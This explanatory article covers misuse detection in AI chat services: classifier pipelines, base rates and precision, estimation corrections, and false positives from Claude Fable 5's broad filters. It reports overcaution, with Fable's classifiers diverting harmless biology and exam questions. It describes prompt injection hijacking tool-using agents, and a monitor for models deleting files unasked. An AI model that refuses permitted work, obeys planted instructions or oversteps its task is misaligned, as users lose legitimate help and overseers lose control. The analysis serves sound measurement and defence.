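# Misuse detection in AI conversations: base rates, false positives and privacy costs

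## How chatbot conversations are screened and what a flag means

Misuse detection means searching what people type into an AI system, and what it produces in reply, for uses that the provider's rules or the law forbid. These include help with a biological weapon, hacking, planned violence and sexual material involving children. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this continuously. There is too much traffic for staff to read it all, so the companies rely on classifiers, which are automated systems that score how likely a message, conversation or account is to belong to a forbidden category. When the score passes a threshold the company has set, the system attaches a flag.

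A flag marks a conversation as possible misuse, but nobody has yet established that misuse took place, and usually it did not. Misuse is so much rarer than harmless use that a detector that seldom errs on any single conversation can still produce mostly false alarms. A false alarm may lead to a stranger reading a private conversation or a user losing an account. Searching for patterns over weeks also requires keeping records of a great many people who did nothing wrong. Whether screening is worth these harms depends on a few numbers that are easy to misread.

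### The path of one conversation

A hypothetical graduate student asks ChatGPT why the respiratory virus in her lab's cell cultures keeps failing to grow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model of the same name, describes the main stages of screening her question would go through.

A fast "topical" classifier first scans the conversation for content about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The student's question is about biology, so the classifier passes it to a slower second system, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model assigns the chatbot's reply to a threat category and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk. OpenAI restricts "dual-use" help, which is useful for both legitimate research and weapons work, and gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example. The student may therefore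 get no answer unless her institution has joined OpenAI's access programme for vetted biologists.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while composing a reply. If they resemble the activations that precede harmful content, the text pauses on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether it may continue. This can happen many times in one session. OpenAI wrote in its earlier system card for GPT-5 that its two-tier system scans the user's messages, the results of any outside tools and the final output at several points in every turn.

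Blocking a reply doesn't restrict the account. But if the student's account keeps crossing a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, withdraw the most advanced biology features, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes human review most clearly. Automated tools first flag content using methods that include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case to colleagues for a closer look, or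 ban the user, who can appeal. The company makes a referral, a voluntary report to the police or another authority, only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds milder measures, such as warnings and limits on sharing content. A provider can also use a fallback, sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

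Microsoft describes a similar sequence for the AI models it hosts, in which it classifies content, scores patterns of use, and then sends flagged material for automated and human review.

In its account of how it fights child sexual abuse, OpenAI states that its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers in such a system can dismiss false alarms, but they never see what the classifier missed. Reports from users and outsiders, which OpenAI also accepts, are one of the few ways to find missed cases.

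Some flags are for misbehaviour by the model, not the user. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for this, which looks for actions such as deleting files without being asked. Any count of human misuse has to exclude these flags.

### Topic, rule and intent

A flag on the student's conversation could be a judgment that the topic is sensitive, that she broke a rule, or that she intends harm.

The topical classifier identifies only the topic, so it might correctly flag a teenager's biology homework. The safety reasoner comes closer to applying the rules, but it still assesses content rather than the user's purpose. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI defines "High Risk Dual Use Biology" as any assistance that would meaningfully help someone design, modify or spread a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges in the same definition that such help could also serve vaccine research, so a reply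 can belong in the category even when the user is trying to prevent or cure a disease.

Intent is even harder to judge, and rule-breaking is an unreliable sign of it. Many people try to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot from curiosity or boredom. OpenAI also notes that a person planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT, and says its criteria for contacting the police allow for that. The company says it uses human reviewers partly because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

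Because companies lack direct evidence of intent, they look for repetition. Microsoft gives a higher abuse score to recurring conduct that suggests a purpose, such as repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts to chain software exploits together or to hunt for vulnerabilities at scale. Repetition is a reasonable signal, since someone building a weapon would probably need help more than once. But a security tester whom a bank pays to break into its systems also asks for exploits repeatedly, and so looks more suspicious over time. OpenAI concedes that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in such fields and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. It tries to address this with the vetted-access programmes, which only help people who know about them and qualify.

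So one flag on a student can be right about the topic, arguable about whether a rule was broken, and wrong about the student's intent. A statement that "90% of flags were correct" means little unless readers know which of these the checkers judged.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

Companies also differ in whether they count flagged messages, whole conversations, accounts or people, and totals in one unit cannot be converted into another without further data.

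In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The example concerns mental health rather than misuse, but it shows how a rate depends on whether messages or users are counted. The share of users is about seven times the share of messages because a user writes many messages, and a few worrying ones are enough to put that user in the count.

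The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking uses yet another unit, the model output. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would break it before any other safeguard took effect. That figure does not measure how many users harass people, because one persistent user could account for hundreds of bad outputs and another could ask for abuse and be refused every time.

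Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. One person may open several accounts, so OpenAI tries to ban a user's other accounts along with the first. A business customer may serve thousands of people through an app that connects to a model with a single account. OpenAI lets such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against the person responsible without affecting the others.

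The false positive rate also depends on whether flags are counted per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent of each other. A harmless conversation of 20 messages then has about a 2% chance of getting at least one false flag, and a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages over a year has a 63% chance. Real errors are not independent, because people return to the same subjects. False flags will therefore be concentrated among people such as virologists, crime novelists and security testers, while most users never get one.

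However, larger units make some risks easier to detect. OpenAI points out that signals of risk can be scattered across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A classifier that scores messages one at a time will miss some of these signals, while one that reads the whole history requires all of it to be available.

### From error rates to precision

Once the unit and the question are settled, every screened item falls into one of four groups. The table below shows the size of each group for a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day. One conversation in 100,000 is real misuse. The classifier catches 95% of those conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

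| | Real misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 950 (true positives) | 99,999 (false positives) | 100,949 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 (false negatives) | 99,899,001 (true negatives) | 99,899,051 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all screened items that really are misuse: 1,000 out of 100 million, or 0.001%.
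- *Recall* is the share of real misuse that the system flags: 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the system flags: 99,999 out of 99,999,000, or 0.1%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real misuse: 950 out of 100,949, or about 0.9%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that one in every 1,000 harmless conversations is flagged, not that one in every 1,000 flags is wrong. In this example, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong.

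The general formula follows directly from the table:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both misuse and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged. When misuse is very rare, the factor (1 − base rate) is almost exactly 1, and the false-positive rate makes up most of the denominator.

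In this example, reducing the false-positive rate can raise precision far more than improving recall. Perfect recall would add 50 true flags and raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to nearly 9%. For half the flags to be correct, false flags would have to fall to 950 to match the true flags. Across 99,999,000 harmless conversations, that is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. If misuse were a hundred times more common, at one conversation in 1,000, the original classifier would reach 49% precision.

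Overall accuracy is useless as a guide here. The classifier in the table judges 99.9% of conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would judge 99.999% correctly.

A flag still raises the chance that a conversation is misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. That justifies reviewing the conversation, but is a poor reason to ban anyone. If each review took five minutes, a day's flags would occupy more than 1,000 people for an eight-hour shift.

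### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Computer security ran into this problem decades ago with software that monitors network logs for break-ins. The classic paper on it is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

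*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the fuller journal version published in 2000, describes a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. The base rate is then 20 records in a million, twice that of the chatbot example. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, 66% of alarms would be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls only to 58%. As in the chatbot example, the share of alarms that are genuine depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

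Axelsson's example also shows that the number of false alarms depends heavily on the unit a detector scores. He groups each day's records by tens into 100,000 "events". With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that scores events raises one false alarm a day, while one that scores single records would raise ten.

Axelsson's paper also considers the person who answers the alarm, which sets it apart from a textbook exercise. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and by then, Axelsson writes, "no one will care when the alarm goes off". He thinks most operators would learn to distrust the system even if only half of its alarms were false. This part of the argument has weaker support than the arithmetic, because Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators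 in power stations, paper mills and ships. The concern still applies to chatbot companies, at least to the people who do the final review, though not to an automated second check.

He did not expect better hardware to solve the problem, because faster computers would produce more log data while the number of intruders stayed the same. The same has happened with chatbots on a much larger scale.

### Why test scores do not carry over

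Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. For biological threats, OpenAI said it had put recall first and that its system would sometimes block safe uses. In tests it published with GPT-5, the topical classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. The reasoning monitor behind it had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65% on deliberately difficult prompts.

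The 65% precision, though far higher than 0.9%, was measured on the test set. The topical classifier's 74% is the share of its flags that concerned biology, and it doesn't show how many concerned misuse.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are real, changes from one setting to another. Their detector scanned a stock-index futures price for sudden jumps and treated each jump as a sign of an economic announcement. They checked the detections against official calendars. On dates when the US central bank always made an announcement, precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which brought a jobs report, it was 91%. On a run of mid-month business days, about 10% of which brought inflation figures, it fell to 18%. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the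 third, while the precision formula, which takes the base rate into account, predicted 17.7%.

Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from tests to live traffic better than precision does, though not perfectly. OpenAI's test of the reasoning monitor included borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. Everyday biology questions should be easier to clear, so the false-positive rate is probably lower in live traffic, which would raise precision. But the base rate of misuse is almost certainly far lower too, which would reduce precision. OpenAI's table lists recall and precision but no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out whether precision is higher or lower in live traffic than in the test.

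Newer language models used as detectors also produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examined models as judges of hidden manipulation in other models' answers and reports that GPT-4.1's precision collapsed when only 5% of the cases were real. That is 5,000 times the base rate in the chatbot example. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms when 2% of entries were bad.

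The *HALLMARK* analysis also identifies recall divided by the false-positive rate as the quantity for choosing between two detectors. Multiplying the odds of misuse before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The invented chatbot classifier has a ratio of 950. GPT-5.1's result on citations implies a ratio of about 2, so its flag only roughly doubled the odds. Ranking detectors by this ratio gives the same order at any base rate, although their precision changes with the base rate.

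This is also the argument for screening in layers. The first classifier in the invented example flags 100,949 conversations, and misuse is more than 900 times as common among them as in the original traffic. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave 855 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 46%. The calculation assumes that the first classifier's false positives are no harder for the second check to classify than other harmless conversations, which is optimistic, since a virologist's question can trigger both. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of these false positives, precision would drop to 8%. Either way, the two checks together miss 145 of the day's 1,000 real cases, compared with 50 for the first alone.

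## Estimating real misuse from the number of flags

In the chatbot example, the amount of misuse was known, and the number of flags was calculated from it. A real company knows how many conversations its classifier flagged and wants to know how many were misuse. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Their standard solution is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978.

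### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The denominator of the precision formula in the last section is the flag rate, the share of all conversations that the classifier flags:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction by solving this equation for the base rate:

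base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if nobody misused the service. The denominator is the chance that a conversation involving misuse is flagged, minus the chance that a harmless one is. If the two chances are equal, the denominator is zero and the number of flags gives no information about misuse.

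In the chatbot example, the classifier flags 100,949 of 100 million conversations, a flag rate of 0.10095%, and its recall is 95%. The answer depends on what the company believes about its false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated base rate | Misuse conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1 in 8,700 | about 11,500 |
| 0.10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.11% | impossible (negative) | about −9,500 |

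An error of one hundredth of a percentage point multiplies the estimate by more than eleven or pushes it below zero. Errors in recall change the estimate much less. If recall were really 50%, the estimate in the middle row would rise only to about 1,900.

A negative answer means that at least one input is wrong or that chance has produced unusually few flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.11%, harmless conversations alone would have caused about 110,000 flags, more than the classifier raised. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R, has an example with real data from a blood test for a stomach bacterium in 151 young children. The test wrongly comes back positive for 7.3% of uninfected people, so about 11 positives would be expected even if none of the children were infected. Only six tested positive, and the correction gives an estimate of −4 infections per 100 children.

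Impossible answers rule out some false-positive rates. In the chatbot example, the rate can't be much above 0.101%. At the other extreme, if every flag were correct, there would be about 106,000 misuse conversations a day. The flag count and the recall together therefore place the true number between zero and about 106,000.

To narrow that range to within 50% of the true 1,000, the company would have to measure the false-positive rate to within about 0.0005 percentage points. By the usual formula for sampling error, that would take a random sample of about 170 million conversations known to be harmless, which is more than a day's traffic.

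The correction can leave a wide range even for a medical condition that is far more common than misuse. Edwards and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an infection rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated in a study with only 32 uninfected participants, one of whom tested positive.

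### When the number of flags rises

Suppose the daily count of flags rises by 10%, to about 111,000. If the error rates and traffic haven't changed, the correction attributes the rise to more than 10,000 additional misuse conversations, an elevenfold increase. But the count would also rise by 10% if the service gained 10% more users, or if the false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%. If real misuse doubled, the classifier would raise only 950 more flags, an increase of less than 1%, which the change in traffic at the start of a university term could easily hide.

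Dividing flags by total conversations removes the effect of growth, but not the effects of a new classifier or a broader policy. To measure those effects, a company can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. Pinterest does something similar when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write that whenever the company updates the model that guides its sampling, it compares estimates under the old and new versions.

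Pinterest also treats unexpected rises as suspect. Its language-model labeller mislabels both harmless and violating items, but when violations are rare there are far more harmless items to mislabel, so the errors mostly push the measured rate up. When an alert fires, staff rerun the labeller on the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting the rise as real.

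Changes in harmless traffic can also shift the false-positive rate, even if the classifier stays the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this with AI agents that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Attackers hijack such an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, so the user is usually a victim rather than a suspect. The main test set contained 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, all synthetic.

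One detector, a simple statistical model of which tools an agent called and how it behaved, caught 77% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. The test set was split evenly between the two, so about 80% of the detector's flags were correct. The researchers then calculated this share, called precision, for rarer attacks. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, precision would fall to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. At 0.1% of sessions, it would be 0.4%, or about 250 alerts for each attack found.

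The mix of harmless sessions mattered as much as the attack rate. The test set included 225 difficult harmless sessions, or "hard negatives", and the detector flagged 39% of them, compared with 12% of ordinary sessions. With attacks at 2%, precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. A chatbot company might see a similar shift if a disease outbreak led millions of people to ask about viruses.

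Unfamiliar tools had an even larger effect. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as though the agents had moved to software the detector had never seen, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. At a 2% attack rate, alerts would have more than tripled with no change in the number of attacks.

These detectors were much cruder than the invented chatbot classifier, so their precision figures are weak evidence about chatbots. More sophisticated detectors also had problems. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor in which a language model judges each of the agent's actions, had an implied precision between 0.054 and 0.320 at a 2% attack rate, depending on the model and the benchmark. A detector that read the full text of each session flagged no harmless sessions on one benchmark, but did about as well as guessing on another. It had apparently learned the templates used to generate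 the synthetic sessions.

Shifts like these make it risky to measure error rates once and reuse them every month. The same problem can arise in AI evaluation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers, using error rates estimated from labelled examples. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a grader's error rates on one model and reused them to compare two. The corrected comparison was worse than the raw one if the grader's error rates differed enough between the models. In one test on real benchmark questions, the corrected comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Comparing this month's flags with last month's using a single set of error rates carries the same risk.

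A count of zero can be equally misleading. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes led to a flag. For defects of this kind, recall and the false-positive rate were both zero, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

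### Reading random samples

Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations is more dependable. In the chatbot example, a sample of 1,000 flags would contain about nine real cases. Allowing for chance, finding nine would put the precision between roughly 0.4% and 1.7%, or between 400 and 1,700 correct flags a day. At five minutes each, the reading would take about 83 hours. This is far less work than labelling 170 million harmless conversations, and it measures precision directly, so the company doesn't need to know its false-positive rate.

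Repeating the exercise each month under the same written rules would give some idea of whether misuse is rising. Samples this small would reveal only large changes, since even an increase from 9 cases to 18 could be due to chance.

A sample of flagged conversations leaves out any misuse that the classifier missed. Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in its figures on hate speech. Of the hate speech the company removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it, but that percentage left out hate speech that neither the systems nor users had caught. Facebook preferred to measure prevalence, which it estimated by labelling a sample of all the content people saw on the site. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

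The method is much harder to apply to very rare misuse. In the chatbot example, the classifier misses 50 cases a day among 99.9 million unflagged conversations, or about one in two million. When a random sample contains no misuse, the true rate is below 3 divided by the sample size with 95% confidence, an approximation called the rule of three. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no misuse, the classifier could still be missing 30,000 cases a day. To show that it missed fewer than 1,000 a day, they would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding any misuse, which would take 25,000 hours.

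The reviewers' mistakes also start to matter. If they wrongly judged one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be misuse, they would report about ten cases in the sample of 10,000, and almost certainly all ten would be false. Any apparent misuse found among unflagged conversations therefore needs a second reading before anyone uses it to estimate how much misuse the classifier missed.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of conversations the company has to read. The company sorts conversations into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look, reads more from the suspicious groups, and weights each case of misuse it finds by the number of conversations that case represents. Pinterest uses a continuous version, where an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that including the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the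 samples for three policy areas. The score affects only which items enter the sample. A separate model then labels them, and the weights remove the bias towards risky-looking content.

Favouring high-scoring items too strongly when sampling can widen the margin of error. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, moderately favouring high scores narrowed the margin by 46%. Favouring them much more strongly made the margin nearly three times as wide as in the moderate case, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled then carried very large weights.

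For the chatbot, suppose that 40 of the 50 missed conversations are among the million unflagged ones with the highest scores. Reading 100,000 of that million would turn up about four. The other ten are scattered among 98.9 million conversations with lower scores. If reviewers read 10,000 of those, each would represent about 9,900 conversations, so finding one case of misuse would add about 9,900 to the estimate, and finding none would add nothing. Stratification therefore helps find misuse that the classifier almost flagged, but does little to find a kind that the classifier fails to recognise at all, which may be the kind a company most needs to know about.

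Sampling unflagged traffic also intrudes on the privacy of people whom no system suspected, because a person or a model has to read their private conversations. Pinterest limits the consequences by using the labels only for measurement, never to act against a user or a post.

### Adding a second check

A second check by a reviewer who passes 90% of true flags and 1% of false ones would raise precision from 0.9% to about 46%, as calculated in the last section, if the two checks err independently. An estimate of misuse based on the remaining 1,855 or so conversations would also be much less sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the company were wrong by a tenth about the combined rate, its estimate would change by only about 12%, whereas the same relative error in the first classifier's rate changed the earlier estimate more than elevenfold.

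If the checks were independent, a third one of the same quality would bring precision to 99%, though the system would then catch only 77% of real misuse. The checks probably aren't independent, so the 1% figure has to be measured on the first classifier's actual false positives, not on random harmless conversations.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) offers a small example of shared errors. Flynt simulated 51 days of records at a company where a few employees were a security risk, and asked ten language models to identify those employees. The main scores covered two of them, one disgruntled and one malicious. In the first stage, each model read a week of records at a time and escalated anyone who looked suspicious. In the second, the same model read each escalated employee's full record, including Slack messages, and gave a verdict.

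All ten models escalated an innocent employee whose account the malicious colleague had broken into after a phone scam. Eight still classified him as suspicious after reading everything. The records showed that he had logged in normally from his own device on the same day, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited this in its verdict without clearing him. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 identified that someone else had used his account. The eight came from several developers, so a second check with another developer's model would usually have repeated the mistake. One employee in one simulated company is too little evidence to estimate how often checks share errors, but the case shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly.

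The study also illustrates how a summary score can hide false alarms. Flynt ranked the models by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both identified the two culprits and wrongly accused one innocent person, so each had a precision of two thirds, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. But DeepSeek escalated three people, while Llama escalated 41. F1 covers only the final verdicts, so it leaves out the loss of privacy for the 38 additional innocent employees whose messages Llama read after escalating them, which is a large part of the harm when a company scans private conversations.

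### From flagged conversations to flagged users

False flags also accumulate for each user. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user receives at least one is:

1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^(number of conversations)

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, the same as for the 1,000 messages in the last section. Among 10 million such users, 6.3 million would be flagged. The number of users flagged in a year can therefore be very large without any misuse, and it grows as people use the service more.

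Requiring several flags before acting helps, but less for the heaviest users. If the company acted only after three flags, the risk would drop to 8% for the user with 1,000 conversations but would still be 58% for someone with 3,000. Requiring more flags helps even less when errors cluster by subject. A virologist whose conversations trigger false flags 1% of the time would expect ten in the first 1,000 and would almost certainly reach three.

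### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known published estimates of rare events in chatbot traffic concern mental health rather than misuse, but they raise the same difficulties. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.07% figure mentioned earlier for possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from the same post, which also estimated that 0.15% of users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

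OpenAI gave only percentages. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently cited 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* uses that total to estimate that about 560,000 people a week could be showing signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million could be showing signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI says the categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

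To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and analysed live traffic. It did not say how many conversations it examined, what the detector's recall and false-positive rate were, or whether it had corrected the percentages for errors.

The company called the figures an initial analysis that might "change materially" and warned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the result. It added in a footnote that catching a useful share of cases means accepting some false positives, as in testing for a rare disease.

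The Rogan–Gladen correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 0.07% is a raw flag rate and the detector catches 80% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania. The true number is then about 600,000 people a week if the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, but about 100,000 if it wrongly flags 0.06%. Both false-positive rates are very low, and nothing OpenAI published rules out either.

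The two suicide figures measure different things. The figure for users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. None of the figures is a count of diagnoses. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, not whether users were ill.

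The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This does not imply that ChatGPT fails 9% of the 1.2 million people each week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns against this kind of inference for its new mental health and emotional reliance tests. The company built those tests around cases that its models handled badly, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

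OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and tools, and cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with these. If the reported share of weekly users showing signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, that could mean that 240,000 more of the same 800 million users were in distress, or that the detector was wrongly flagging that many more.

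## Claude Fable 5: a broad filter and its false positives

The number of flags also depends on how broadly a company defines what its classifier should catch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a very broad definition when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and changed it several times over the next three months.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds extra classifiers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

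Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the new models could do more real science. For example, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. Gene therapists need that skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it.

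At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company also began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives.

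### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is the share of all sessions that had a fallback, whether or not the fallback was a mistake. A false-positive rate would be the share of harmless sessions that had one.

How much the two rates differ depends on what "harmless" means. If it means the user intended no harm, nearly all sessions are harmless and the rates are almost equal. Suppose 4% of sessions had a fallback and one session in 10,000 was real misuse. Even if the classifiers caught all the misuse, they would also have diverted 3.99% of the harmless sessions.

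Anthropic defines a false positive more narrowly, as a classifier flagging content outside its intended scope. A virologist's question about growing a virus is inside that scope, so diverting it counts as correct even if she is working on a vaccine. The 5% figure doesn't measure how many fallbacks were errors under this definition.

The average doesn't describe specialists either, since a biologist might have seen a fallback in almost every session.

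A much smaller estimate appeared in the same week for a different filter. In the original version of Fable's system card, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic estimated that its restrictions on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figure is a share of traffic, not of sessions, and excludes the biology and cybersecurity filters.

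Although the restrictions affect only 0.03% of overall traffic, they could affect a large share of the traffic from the organisations involved. If those organisations sent no more traffic than the average customer, the restrictions would affect more than 30% of it. AI developers are probably much heavier users than average, so the real share is likely to be lower.

### Harmless questions that triggered a fallback

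Users began complaining almost at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. The engineer Addy Osmani was diverted to Opus when he asked for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

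Anecdotes like these can't show how often the filter erred. A pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, comes closer, because it used questions known to be harmless. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
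|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% is a real false-positive rate, but it reflects the tester's choice of subjects. An all-biology exam would have given 100% and an all-mathematics exam close to zero. The samples are also small. The gap the tester emphasises, 15 blocks in school biology against 11 in virology, could easily be chance. Fable blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but by the rule of three its true rate there could still be as high as about 7%.

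Professional testers' results varied just as widely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of this variation probably comes from what each organisation asked, and the 5% for ordinary users probably also depends mostly on what those users asked.

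### The hidden downgrade

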